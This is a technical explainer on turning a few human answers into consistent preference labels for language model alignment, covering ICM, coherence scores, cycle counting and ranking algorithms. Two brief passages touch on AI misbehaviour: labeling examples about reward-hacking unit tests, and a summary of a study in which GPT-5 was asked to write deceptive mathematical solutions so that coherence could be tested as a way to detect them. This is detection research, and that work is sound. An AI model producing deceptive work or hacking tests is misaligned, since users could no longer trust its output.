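# Eliciting consistent binary preference labels from a person with a limited number of questions

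## The task and the two-step procedure

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person or group prefers, usually by asking. When it is used to train language models, each question most commonly has only two possible answers. A *binary preference label* is a yes-or-no judgment about one case, such as "yes" for the case "reply A is better than reply B". A *labeling* gives one label to every case in a set, so a labeling of 2,000 comparisons is a list of 2,000 yeses and noes. The goal is a labeling that reflects the values of one person or group. Hardly anyone will answer 2,000 questions, so the *query budget*, which is the number of questions the person can answer, might be 20.

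One family of methods is meant to turn 20 answers into 2,000 labels by alternating two steps. In one step, the person answers a question about a selected case. In the other, a computer searches for the set of labels, one for each case, that best fits the answers so far, the rules of logic, and a probabilistic model of which labels tend to go together.

### What the labels are for

Many preference labels are used to train a reward model, which gives each reply a numerical score for quality. Lambert (2025) describes the usual sequence in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preference data, fit a reward model to the data, and tune the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

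The other use needs far fewer labels. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) put labeled cases into a language model's prompt as examples of what a group values, then asked the model about new cases. The groups were defined by country, political affiliation or type of user. They used examples because a principle such as "be helpful and harmless" can be interpreted in many ways, and examples narrow down the interpretation.

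Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, give the task a mathematical form. Each case consists of a prompt and two replies, and a vector z of numerical features describes it. The label y is 1 if the person prefers the first reply and 0 otherwise. An unknown vector θ stands for the person's preferences, and

P(y = 1) = ψ(z·θ),

where ψ is an increasing function, typically the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The correct label for a case is then the sign of z·θ. A questioning strategy succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it gets the sign right for every case in the set, including all those it never asked about. The aim is to succeed with as few questions as possible. The setup assumes that a single fixed θ lies behind all the answers and that no case is an exact tie. Real people may violate both assumptions.

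### Four replies and 64 labelings

For example, four replies to the same prompt, A, B, C and D, make six pairs. The person can prefer either reply in each pair, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible labelings.

Most of these 64 labelings make little sense as preferences because they violate *transitivity*, the rule that A over B and B over C imply A over C. A labeling obeys this rule exactly when its six labels rank the four replies, and four replies have 4! = 24 rankings. The other 40 labelings each contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

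*Logical consistency* is wider and means obeying whatever fixed rules apply to the cases. Another such rule is that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both hold. Counting each pair once guarantees that this rule is met. Some data sets instead list both directions as separate cases. The six pairs would then become 12 cases with 4,096 labelings, of which only 64 give opposite labels to the two directions of every pair.

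Transitivity rules out many labelings, and a larger share of them as the set of replies grows. Ten replies make 45 pairs and about 35 trillion possible labelings, but only 3,628,800 of these correspond to rankings. Transitivity alone can't determine which ranking matches the person's preferences. For example, if the person's true order is A, B, C, D, then the order D, C, B, A is also transitive but wrong on all six pairs.

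### Why not just ask?

The obvious reason to limit the number of questions is cost. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate that a human preference label costs about $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid its crowdworkers. At that rate, 10,000 human labels cost about $13,000. A machine-made label costs about one cent on their helpfulness task, including the cost of generating the conversation. Human labels that require expert judgment, as in medical assistance, presumably cost a good deal more.

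When the labels have to reflect one particular person's preferences, time matters more than money. A hundred replies make 4,950 pairs, and judging them all at half a minute each would take more than 40 hours. The person's way of deciding may also change over that time. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) points out that people may start with complex ways of deciding and simplify them as they make more choices.

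*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) describes interviews in which a language model asks people free-form questions, and reports that these sometimes captured preferences more accurately, and with less effort, than conventional methods did. Better questions help, but labels for cases the interview doesn't cover must still be inferred from the answers. In one test of such inference, described in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), a small classifier learned from 500 preference labels and then labeled the remaining data. The result was as useful for training a language model as somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 original labels.

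### Why not just compute?

The case for leaving the person out altogether is stronger than one might expect, because a *base model* has already learned a great deal about what people like, and a search can try to extract that knowledge. A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, with no tuning on human feedback, such as Llama 3.1 70B before its developers turn it into a chat assistant.

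The search maximises *mutual predictability*, which is how well a language model predicts each label from all the others. In the four-reply example, which has six labels, this is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to each label when given the other five.

*Coherence*, which is closely related to mutual predictability, is the logarithm of the joint probability that a model assigns to the whole labeling. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with sauces. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.3 to mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and 0.175 to each of four combinations without mayonnaise, one of which is mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. Mustard is then more likely than mayonnaise on burgers, by 0.35 to 0.30, and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. But the most likely combination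 is mayonnaise on both, with a coherence of log₂ 0.3 ≈ −1.74, compared with log₂ 0.175 ≈ −2.51 for each of the others. Mutual predictability also favors mayonnaise on both, which scores 0 because each choice makes the other certain, while mustard with ketchup scores −2.

The search maximises a *consistency score*, which usually combines logical and probabilistic terms. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced *Internal Coherence Maximization* (ICM), an algorithm that uses no human labels. Its score rewards mutual predictability and penalises each contradiction. In the paper's test on comparisons between chatbot replies, models trained on ICM's labels reached 68.0% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for models trained on labels from human annotators.

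But the base model already has a concept of helpfulness. Wen and colleagues also built a task around an idiosyncratic taste, in which the better of two poems was whichever mentioned the word "sun". The instructions asked only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. This is unsurprising, because only the person with the taste knew the rule, and nobody had asked them about it.

A search can also find the wrong concept. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that use either no human labels or only labels from an easier task. They left out ICM but included a method that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, all but one kind of method produced labels that tracked political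 leaning more closely than correctness. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people use these methods when they have no correct labels to check against.

### The procedure in outline

The person's answers supply information the model lacks, and the search extends each answer to cases the person never sees. The full procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose a consistency score for labelings.
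2. Search for the labeling with the highest score.
3. Pick the next question with a *selection rule*, for example "ask about the label the model is least sure of".
4. Put that question to the person.
5. Feed the answer into the score or the search.
6. Return to step 2, or stop if the budget has run out or more answers seem unlikely to change anything.

Suppose the first search, with no answers yet, returns the ranking A, B, C, D, and the model is least sure about B against D. The person prefers D. One way to use this answer is as a *hard constraint*, which the search may not change. Fixing D over B leaves 12 of the 24 rankings. It also changes labels the person wasn't asked about. The old labels B over C and C over D form a cycle with D over B, so at least one of them has to flip, which means the answer changes at least two of the six labels. The model's probabilities determine which of the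 old labels flip.

The alternative is to treat the answer as *soft evidence*, which raises the score of every labeling that agrees with it without ruling out the rest. If the other labels supported B over D strongly enough, the search could then keep B over D, in effect treating the person's answer as a mistake.

Mahbub and colleagues ran one round of this loop, using ICM for the search and treating the answers as hard constraints. The "person" in their test was a country, and the answers were majority responses to an opinion survey. The country was therefore a *simulated respondent*, meaning stored labels or a model used in place of a live person. Simulated respondents cost little and never get tired, which makes experiments easier but is also a reason for some caution about the results. The same survey majorities served as *gold labels*, the labels that an evaluation treats as correct.

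### Three targets

A label could be called correct if it matches what the person would say now, what the person would say after reflection, or what is true. These three standards are easy to confuse.

Suppose reply A is fluent but contains an arithmetic mistake, while reply B is clumsy but correct. The person prefers A when asked on the spot, but prefers B after working through the sums. A's mistake is there whether or not the person checks for it.

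*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) reviews psychological research suggesting that immediate judgments tend to rely on readily accessible cues such as fluency, while reflective ones can take in consequences and longer-term goals. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) says that people in unfamiliar contexts often have no ready-made preference and form one by reflecting. If so, "what the person would say now" may not be very definite before someone asks. A later answer is not necessarily better. *Moral Change or Noise?* notes that someone who has simplified their way of deciding may have arrived at a well-formed preference, or may have stopped weighing information that ought to count.

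Consistency seems most relevant when the target is a person's considered judgment. Philosophers call the end point of reflecting on one's judgments reflective equilibrium, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the method as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgments in the light of argument and theory. Both Qiu and colleagues and Mahbub and colleagues appeal to this idea in support of coherence. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because in reflective equilibrium the person adjusts their own judgments with arguments in view, whereas a search adjusts labels until they fit the probabilities of a model trained on text. Mahbub and colleagues themselves call those probabilities a proxy for human values.

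Some cases may have no true answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed arithmetic solutions with normative political claims and hoped the political claims would get middling scores. The methods they tested produced scores about as confident for the political claims as for the arithmetic.

A consistency score measures none of the three targets directly. It is computed from the labels, the logical rules and the model's probabilities, and the person contributes only a handful of answers. Similarly, the model that produced Banerjee and colleagues' labels agreed with its own majority verdict on helpfulness in 91.9% of repeated votes, but they note that such stability does not imply agreement with human preferences. Coherence can even fall while accuracy rises, as happened in Mahbub and colleagues' test after the human answers came in.

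Reported accuracy figures need the same care, because gold labels represent different things in different studies and tasks. The labels show whether a solution is correct in Wen and colleagues' arithmetic task, and the majority vote of four people in their chatbot task. In Mahbub and colleagues' surveys, the labels show what most respondents in a country said. None of these labels shows what anyone would say after reflection.

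### Two meanings of convergence

"Convergence" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the search settles on a labeling for a fixed set of answers, or that the labeling stops changing as answers accumulate.

The search algorithm of Qiu and colleagues repeatedly picks a case at random and redraws its label from the model's probabilities given all the other current labels. They prove that, if the algorithm can reach every labeling, its chance of being at a given labeling approaches a value proportional to 2^(βχ) as the number of steps grows. Here χ is the coherence of that labeling, and β controls how strongly the algorithm favours high coherence. The theorem gives no useful bound on how many steps this takes, and they warn that a large β can make the algorithm explore very slowly. With four replies, the search is unnecessary because a computer can check all 64 labelings.

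In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) choose in advance which lists of replies to show people. They prove a bound on the largest squared error in the predicted ratings that shrinks roughly as d²/n, where n is the number of questions and d is the number of features describing each reply. Doubling the number of questions therefore roughly halves the bound. Like Zhao and Jun, they assume that one fixed set of preferences generates every answer. If someone changes their mind halfway through, there is no fixed set of preferences for the labels to converge on.

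Neither kind of convergence guarantees the other. A search can settle on A, B, C, D before the person has answered any questions, and the first answer can overturn that result. A weak search can also return a different labeling from every random start even after the person has answered plenty of questions.

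## Scoring how consistent a labeling is

The search maximises a score, so it cannot distinguish between labelings with the same score. Logical rules only separate possible labelings from impossible ones. Ranking the possible ones also requires a probabilistic model.

### Logical rules

Three rules cover most preference data: transitivity, asymmetry and mutual exclusion. *Asymmetry* means that A over B and B over A can't both hold, so the two cases need opposite labels if ties aren't allowed. *Mutual exclusion* applies when several cases are rival answers to one question. Mahbub and colleagues need this rule for their surveys, in which "most people in Brazil would answer 'should'" and "most people in Brazil would answer 'shouldn't'" are separate cases.

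The simplest score is minus the number of violations. A computer can find violations of asymmetry and mutual exclusion by checking pairs of labels. Transitivity involves three labels at a time, but the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith found a shortcut in 1940. Suppose every pair of n replies has one label, and reply i wins w_i of its comparisons. The number of three-way cycles is

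T = C(n,3) − Σ C(w_i,2),

where C(n,3) = n(n−1)(n−2)/6 is the number of ways to choose three replies, and C(w,2) = w(w−1)/2. The formula works because, in any three replies without a cycle, exactly one reply beats the other two. A reply with w wins does this in C(w,2) triples. The sum therefore counts all the triples without a cycle, and subtracting it leaves the cycles. Longer cycles need no separate check, since a full set of pairwise labels that contains a longer cycle always contains a three-way one too.

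Four replies form four triples. In the ranking A, B, C, D, the replies win 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons, so T = 4 − (3 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 0. If the label for B and D is reversed so that D wins, A still has three wins, but B, C and D have one each, so T = 4 − 3 = 1. Of the 40 labelings that aren't rankings, 16 have one cycle and 24 have two. Two is the maximum for four replies without ties, but *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) shows that allowing ties raises the maximum to four.

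To compare sets of different sizes, one can divide by the maximum. This gives the coefficient of consistency,

ζ = 1 − T/T_max,

where T_max is n(n² − 4)/24 for even n and n(n² − 1)/24 for odd n. A ranking has ζ = 1. A low value is harder to interpret, because random labels put a quarter of all triples in cycles. With four replies that is one cycle on average, so random labels have an average ζ of 0.5. With ten replies the average is 0.25, and it approaches zero only for large sets.

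In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) used ζ to check language models that compared people in need of housing or emergency care. They point out that a judge could shuffle the candidates at random before each run, answer every comparison according to that order, and get a perfect ζ each time, even though the rankings from different runs would be unrelated. In their experiments with three models, Llama always had the highest ζ, but Qwen gave the most repeatable rankings. They also note that ζ can't detect a bias that a judge applies with perfect consistency.

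In simulations, *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) found that a test that counts cycles also has limited power to detect when comparisons don't fit the assumed model, because it checks only three items at a time. But the main problem for elicitation is that every ranking has T = 0, including the exact reverse of the person's own.

### Strengths and graded evidence

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, replaces the rule against cycles with probabilities. It gives each reply i a positive strength p_i and sets

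P(i over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

If s_i is the natural logarithm of p_i, this equals 1/(1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j))), which is the logistic formula Zhao and Jun use, with the difference in log strength, s_i − s_j, in place of z·θ.

Suppose A, B, C and D have strengths 8, 4, 2 and 1. The model gives A over B a probability of 2/3, B over D 4/5, and A over D 8/9. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of a whole labeling is the product of its six probabilities, and the score is the logarithm of that product. The labeling that matches the ranking A, B, C, D has probability 0.169. Reversing the label for C and D halves that probability, while reversing the label for A and D divides it by eight. A surprising label therefore lowers the score more when the two replies are further apart in strength.

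A cycle also lowers the probability of a labeling without ruling it out. Changing B over D to D over B creates the cycle from the earlier example and lowers the probability to 0.042. The two most likely rankings that contain D over B are A, D, B, C and A, C, D, B, each with probability 0.021, so the labeling with a cycle scores higher than any ranking that agrees with the person's answer. If the result has to be a ranking, the search has to enforce transitivity as a separate rule.

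The strengths need a source other than the labeling being scored. If the computer fits them to that labeling, it can spread them so far apart that every label in a ranking has a probability close to 1. All 24 rankings then tie for the best score, and the score measures little more than transitivity. The person's answers or a reward model would be better sources.

With only a few answers, the best estimate of a strength can be infinite. If the only answer is D over B, for example, the fit keeps improving as D's strength grows. A penalty on extreme strengths prevents this, but the answer still provides no information about A and C, because the basic Bradley-Terry model uses only each reply's wins and losses.

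### Mutual predictability and the ICM score

A language model can read the replies, so it can connect cases that share no items. ICM uses this ability in its score,

U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D),

where D is the set of cases with their current labels. The first part is mutual predictability,

P(D) = Σ log P_θ(y_i | x_i, all the other labeled cases),

where x_i is the text of case i, y_i is its label, and θ is the base model. To compute one term, a program puts all the other cases and their labels into the prompt, adds case i, and reads off the probability that the model gives to y_i.

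The second part, I(D), adds up c(x_i, y_i, x_j, y_j) over all i and j, where c is 1 if the two labels contradict each other and 0 if they don't. Wen and colleagues describe c as a check for consistency, but the formula only makes sense if c marks contradictions. As written, the sum includes each pair in both orders, so it counts every contradiction twice. The weight α balances the two parts. Wen and colleagues started with α = 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 when the search rejected too many new labels.

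Because c compares two labels at a time, I(D) can't express transitivity. This didn't matter for Wen and colleagues' chatbot data, which had only two replies per prompt. With four replies per prompt, one would have to add the cycle count T as another penalty.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four cases:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
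4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Hacking unit tests means getting a program to pass its automatic checks without making it work properly. Under asymmetry, cases 1 and 2 must have opposite labels, and so must cases 3 and 4, which leaves four of the 16 possible labelings. The model's concept of harmlessness favors "yes" for both 2 and 4, and each of these labels makes the other more likely, so the best of the four labelings is no, yes, no, yes for cases 1 to 4.

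Wen and colleagues give no numbers for this example. The table below uses invented probabilities, with natural logarithms and α = 50.

| Labels for cases 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the other three | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no, yes, no, yes | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| yes, no, yes, no | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102.2 |
| no, yes, yes, no | 0.20 | −6.44 | 0 | −321.9 |
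| yes, yes, yes, yes | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

The first three labelings all satisfy asymmetry, and the sensible one has the highest mutual predictability among them. But the last labeling scores higher still, even though it contains two contradictions. It is the *degenerate solution*, in which every case gets the same label. A model shown three yeses tends to predict a fourth, whatever the cases are about.

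The penalty is too small to prevent this. At α = 50, one contradiction lowers U(D) as much as a fall of 0.04 in P(D), which is roughly the effect of lowering one label's probability from 0.83 to 0.80. With the probabilities in the table, α would have to be below about 18.5 for the sensible labeling to score highest. Wen and colleagues likewise found that maximising U(D) alone left many contradictions, so ICM also repairs them directly during the search.

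### Removing the logical rules

Wen and colleagues tested how much the logical rules matter by running ICM without them. On TruthfulQA, a set of true and false answers to questions that people often get wrong, the results were only moderately worse, and the degenerate solution was rare. On Alpaca, the set of chatbot comparisons, the search almost always ended in the degenerate solution. One plausible reason is that the base model was less accurate on Alpaca to begin with. Without any examples, it was right about 50% of the time there, compared with 60% on TruthfulQA.

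Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues point out in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA uses the gold labels. Two answers to the same question must get the same label if their gold labels match, and opposite labels if they don't. For example, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers to a question about the biggest European city that isn't a seat of national government. The rule forces all four to get the same label, so a model that correctly labels London as wrong also gets the other three right. Removing the rule also removed this leaked information, yet the results got only moderately worse.

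Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability is the most important part of the score. Shrivastava and colleagues' results make this less certain. They used a simpler method that never computes P(D). They prompted the model for labels, made the labels logically consistent, put them into the prompt as examples, and repeated the process. This closed between 83% and 100% of the gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with many gold-labeled ones. They note that the repetition may raise mutual predictability indirectly, so the result doesn't show that it is irrelevant. But the result does suggest that maximising it directly is unnecessary on these data sets.

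### Coherence as a joint probability

Coherence also adds up log probabilities, but it conditions each label only on the labels before it:

χ(D) = Σ log₂ P(y_n | x_n, labeled cases 1 to n−1).

This sum is the logarithm of the joint probability of the whole labeling, by the chain rule of probability. Mutual predictability also conditions each label on the later ones, so its sum generally isn't the logarithm of any joint probability. Statisticians call the mutual predictability sum a pseudo-log-likelihood.

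Mutual predictability and coherence can disagree because improbable labels can still predict each other perfectly. Suppose a model is certain that the labels of the four harmlessness cases follow one of two patterns. The sensible pattern has probability 0.99, and its mirror image, in which lying and hacking are the harmless options, has probability 0.01. Under either pattern, any three labels determine the fourth, so both patterns get a perfect mutual predictability of 0. But the sensible pattern has a coherence of log₂ 0.99 ≈ −0.01, and its mirror image has a coherence of log₂ 0.01 ≈ −6.64. The whole difference comes from the first label, which coherence scores without conditioning on any other labels.

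Coherence also takes less compute than mutual predictability. A language model can produce all of the terms for coherence in one pass through a prompt that lists the labeled cases in order, whereas mutual predictability requires a separate prompt for each case.

The drawback is that a language model's predictions depend on the order of the examples, so the same labeling can get different scores in different orders. Qiu and colleagues say nobody has yet established how large this error can be. Averaging over several random orders should reduce it.

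Coherence doesn't rule out the degenerate solution either. Suppose the first of 2,000 labels has probability 0.5, and each later one has probability 0.95 if all the labels are "yes" but 0.90 in a sensible mixture of "yes" and "no". The uniform labeling then scores higher, with a coherence of about −149 compared with about −305 for the mixture.

There is a theoretical reason to expect coherence to help. A program that uses the model to compress a labeling needs about −χ bits to store it, and short descriptions tend to generalise better. Qiu and colleagues make this precise. If N randomly chosen cases have correct labels, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every labeling's accuracy on those cases differs from its accuracy on the full set by at most

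√((−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N).

With 20 answers and δ = 0.05, the theorem allows a gap of up to 38 percentage points even for a labeling with a perfect coherence of 0. For a labeling with a coherence of −149, the limit is above 100 points, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem helps explain why coherence might work, but its guarantees are too weak to rely on with only 20 questions.

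The choice of model also matters, because every probabilistic score depends on that model's assumptions. Qiu and colleagues computed the coherence of eight chatbots' answers to open-ended research questions and compared it with the chatbots' ratings in a public contest. When base models did the scoring, larger models produced coherence scores that matched the ratings more closely. This trend was weakest for models tuned on human feedback. The experiment is small, but it supports using a base model for scoring, as Wen and colleagues and Mahbub and colleagues did.

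### Does a higher score mean better labels?

A labeling that scores well can be more useful than others of equal accuracy. Wen and colleagues tested this by taking correct labels and flipping some at random until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's. They then put each set of labels into a prompt as examples and measured how well the model labeled new cases. ICM's labels always led to substantially better results. Wen and colleagues suspect that this is because the labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. Unlike random errors, ICM's errors probably follow a pattern consistent with that understanding.

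Mahbub and colleagues ran a similar test with group values. They first compared ICM's labels with gold labels for the same cases, using each set as examples in a chat model's prompt. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

| Data set | Task | With ICM labels | With gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | Predict survey answers in 13 countries | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| OpinionQA | Predict survey answers of US Democrats, Republicans and Independents | 81.9% | 81.0% |
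| Persona-Tailoring | Choose the reply that one of four types of user prefers | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| OvertonBench | Write answers that represent a US political group, rated from 0 to 5 by a language model | 4.29 | 4.44 |

Smaller models did less well. On GlobalOpinionQA, the other five models that Mahbub and colleagues tried mostly recovered half to two-thirds of the benefit of gold labels. One 7-billion-parameter model did worse with ICM's examples than with no examples on three of the four data sets.

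To isolate the effect of coherence, they then randomly changed ICM's labels for each group, making them much less coherent but keeping accuracy within half a percentage point. They averaged the results over five such changes. ICM's original labels did better than the altered ones on all four data sets. Mahbub and colleagues put the advantage at roughly eight points on each of the two surveys, but the average accuracies in their appendix give only 4.7 points for GlobalOpinionQA (71.7% for ICM's labels and 67.0% for the altered ones, with gold labels at 70.9%). ICM's labels had no advantage in one of the four parts into which they split the data.

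The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Across six models and four data sets, ICM's labels beat the accuracy-matched ones in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception involved the same 7-billion-parameter model, on a task where every method did little better than chance.

In an experiment on deception, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest solutions to advanced mathematics problems and others meant to be wrong but convincing. A very small model then scored the solutions in groups of about five related problems. When it scored each solution separately, it gave the deceptive ones higher probabilities. Qiu and colleagues then subtracted the log probabilities of the separate solutions from the coherence of each group, which left only the extent to which the solutions supported each other. The honest solutions scored higher on this measure. Qiu and colleagues caution that they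 had asked GPT-5 to deceive, and that the score may not catch deception that arises in other ways.

### From groups to one person

None of these experiments tested whether a high-scoring labeling matches one particular person's values. The gold labels in Mahbub and colleagues' study are majority views. Persona-Tailoring clusters users into four types by matching keywords in their descriptions, and leaves the modeling of individuals to future work.

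Majority views may well be easier to recover. A base model's training data includes a great deal about what Democrats and Republicans think, and ICM's labels for these two groups were about 90% accurate. For Independents, whose views are more mixed, the labels were 76% accurate, and using them as examples gave no significant improvement over using no examples. An individual's unusual combination of views could be even harder to recover.

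The tests also measured how useful the labels were as examples in a prompt, which is different from whether they were correct. For the type of user who likes scholarly, nuanced conversation, only 58% of ICM's labels were correct, slightly better than the 50% expected from coin flips. Putting those labels into the prompt still raised accuracy on new cases from 66% to 70%, but they would serve someone who wanted the labels themselves poorly.

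On some tasks, examples hardly need correct labels to be useful. Shrivastava and colleagues found that a single Alpaca example with a random label brought the model within one percentage point of its accuracy with several gold-labeled examples. Matching gold labels on such a task is therefore weak evidence that a labeling reflects any person's preferences.

Suppose a person agrees with the majority of their group on 80% of questions. A labeling that reproduced the majority view would be wrong about this person on the other 20%. It could easily have a higher consistency score than the person's true labeling, because the model assigns a higher probability to the majority's combination of views.

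## Searching for the best-scoring labeling

Transitivity and mutual predictability make the best label for one case depend on the labels of the others, so the computer has to compare whole labelings. There are 2ⁿ labelings for n cases, which is about a million for 20 cases and about 10⁶⁰² for 2,000. If the cases could be scored separately, the computer could pick the better label for each in turn, and 2,000 cases would take only 2,000 decisions. *Reverse Supervision at Scale* (2025) points out that the number of labelings doubles with each additional case, and that shortcuts don't remove this exponential worst case unless the problem has some structure they can exploit.

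Exact solvers can use the structure in a score built from logical rules with fixed weights. A score computed by a language model has much less structure, so ICM and competing methods search without any guarantee of finding the best labeling in reasonable time.

### Finding the closest ranking

Suppose every pair of n replies has a label, and some labels form cycles. A natural repair is to find the ranking that contradicts the fewest labels. Computer scientists call this the *minimum feedback arc set problem on tournaments*, where a tournament is a set of items with a winner for every pair. The problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for all instances would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems for which researchers have found none in decades of trying.

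NP-hardness concerns the worst case as n grows, and small instances are easy. For ten replies, a computer can check all 3.6 million rankings. For 20 replies, it can find the best order of every subset, starting with the smallest. For each subset, it tries each member in last place and looks up the best order of the rest. Twenty replies have only about a million subsets. Larger sets often split into smaller ones. If every reply in one group beats every reply outside it, the best ranking puts that group first, and the computer can order the two groups separately.

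Beyond that, one can use integer programming. Let x_ij be 1 if the ranking puts reply i before reply j, and 0 otherwise, and let w_ij be the weight of the evidence for i over j. The task is to minimise

Σ (x_ij·w_ji + x_ji·w_ij) over all pairs,

subject to x_ij + x_ji = 1 for every pair and x_ij + x_jk + x_ki ≥ 1 for every three replies. The last condition rules out cycles. Ostovari and Zarei (2026), in *Improved Combinatorial Approximation for Feedback Arc Set and Rank Aggregation*, give the version that allows fractional values of x_ij, which is easier to solve but may not produce a ranking. Restricting x_ij to 0 and 1 makes the answer exact. A hundred replies need 4,950 independent variables and 323,400 conditions against cycles, which can be manageable if the labels contain few cycles, since a solver can add each condition only when a trial solution breaks it.

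Weighted MaxSAT solvers handle a wider range of rules. Each label becomes a true-or-false variable. Transitivity, asymmetry and mutual exclusion become conditions that must hold, and each piece of evidence becomes a condition that the solver may break for a penalty. If a model gives each label an independent probability p of being true, and the penalty for setting that label to false is log(p/(1 − p)), the labeling with the lowest total penalty is the most probable one that obeys the rules.

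Both kinds of solver need a score made of small, fixed pieces, but in mutual predictability the probability of each label depends on all the others at once. Wen and colleagues describe finding the exact optimum of their score as an integer program that is infeasible for more than about 1,000 cases. The practical limit is far lower, because even with 30 cases a language model would have to supply about 16 billion probabilities to give a general-purpose solver the full problem.

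One can still find an exact solution by giving up mutual predictability and asking the model about each case separately, with no examples in the prompt. When each prompt has only two replies, whichever of the claims "A is better" and "B is better" scores higher gets "yes", and the other gets "no". Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues trained models on labels made this way. The results almost matched those from gold labels on Alpaca and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems where the task is to judge whether a proposed solution is correct, but fell short on TruthfulQA.

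### A fast method with a guarantee

For large sets of replies, the *pivot method* of Ailon, Charikar and Newman, published in 2005, finds a reasonable ranking almost instantly. It works like a common sorting algorithm:

1. Pick one reply at random as the pivot.
2. Put every reply that beats the pivot before it, and every reply that loses to the pivot after it.
3. Repeat within each of the two groups until every group has at most one reply.

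On average, the resulting ranking contradicts at most three times as many labels as the best ranking does. Northwestern University's lecture notes *Ordering Tournaments* give a short proof. The method overrules the label between two replies only when a third reply, which forms a cycle with them, becomes the pivot while all three are still in the same group. Each of the three replies is equally likely to be that pivot, so each label in the cycle has a one-in-three chance of being overruled.

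Let p_t be the probability that the method breaks cycle t in this way. The method then overrules Σp_t labels on average. For any one label, the sum of p_t/3 over all the cycles that contain it is the probability that the method overrules that label, so it is at most 1. The best ranking must overrule at least one label in every cycle, so the sums for the labels it overrules add up to at least Σp_t/3. Since each of those sums is at most 1, the best ranking must overrule at least Σp_t/3 labels, which is a third of the pivot method's average.

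In the earlier example with four replies, A beats everything, and B over C, C over D and D over B form a cycle. If B is the first pivot, the method returns A, D, B, C. Starting with C gives A, B, C, D, and starting with D gives A, C, D, B. Each order contradicts one label, the fewest possible. But the method returns A, B, C, D a third of the time, and that order contradicts D over B, the only label that came from the person. Counting contradictions gives the person's answer the same weight as any other label, so the answer needs a larger weight or protection from being overruled.

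The guarantees get weaker when each pair has a probability instead of a plain yes or no, and the penalty for overruling a preference is its probability. The original pivot method then guarantees only a result within a factor of five of the optimum. Ostovari and Zarei reduced this factor to three by placing a reply before the pivot with a probability equal to its probability of beating the pivot, instead of always following the more likely direction. Methods that first solve the fractional program reach a factor of 2.127 but take far longer. Another method can get as close to the optimum as desired, but its running time grows too quickly with the desired precision to be practical.

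For plain yes-or-no labels, the factor-of-three guarantee is useful only when the best ranking contradicts fewer than a sixth of the labels, because for any ranking, either it or its reverse contradicts at most half of them. In practice, one would run the method many times, keep the best ranking, and then try moving single replies up or down in it.

### How ICM searches

ICM has to run a language model each time it evaluates the score, which takes a lot of compute. It borrows from *simulated annealing*, a general search technique that sometimes accepts a worse solution, especially early on, to avoid settling too soon. Wen and colleagues' algorithm works as follows.

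1. Choose eight cases at random, give them random labels, and repair any contradictions among them.
2. Sample a case, which may or may not have a label already. Unlabeled cases with a logical connection to labeled ones are about 100 times more likely to come up.
3. Give the case whichever label the base model finds more probable, given all the other current labels.
4. Repair contradictions. Pick a contradictory pair, list the combinations of labels that would be consistent, and take the one with the highest score U, provided it improves the score. Repeat up to a fixed number of times.
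5. Compare the new score with the old one. If the difference Δ is positive, keep the changes. Otherwise keep them with probability e^(Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the search.
6. Return to step 2.

The search makes repairs before it compares scores because a correct new label may contradict several wrong old ones. If it compared scores immediately, it would reject the new label without first trying to change the old ones.

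The number of starting labels is a compromise. Without any, the model has no examples and its labels are close to random. Wen and colleagues also tried starting with a label for every case, either assigned at random or produced by the model without examples, and found that the search often got stuck in a poor labeling.

The temperature at step n is

T = max(0.01, 10 / (1 + 0.99·log n)).

With natural logarithms, T starts at 10, drops to 1.8 by step 100 and reaches about 1.3 at step 1,000. It never reaches the minimum of 0.01 in practice, because that would take around e¹⁰⁰⁹ steps. At the usual setting of α = 50, a fall of 0.1 in mutual predictability gives Δ = −5. The search accepts such a change 61% of the time at the first step, 6% at step 100 and 2% at step 1,000.

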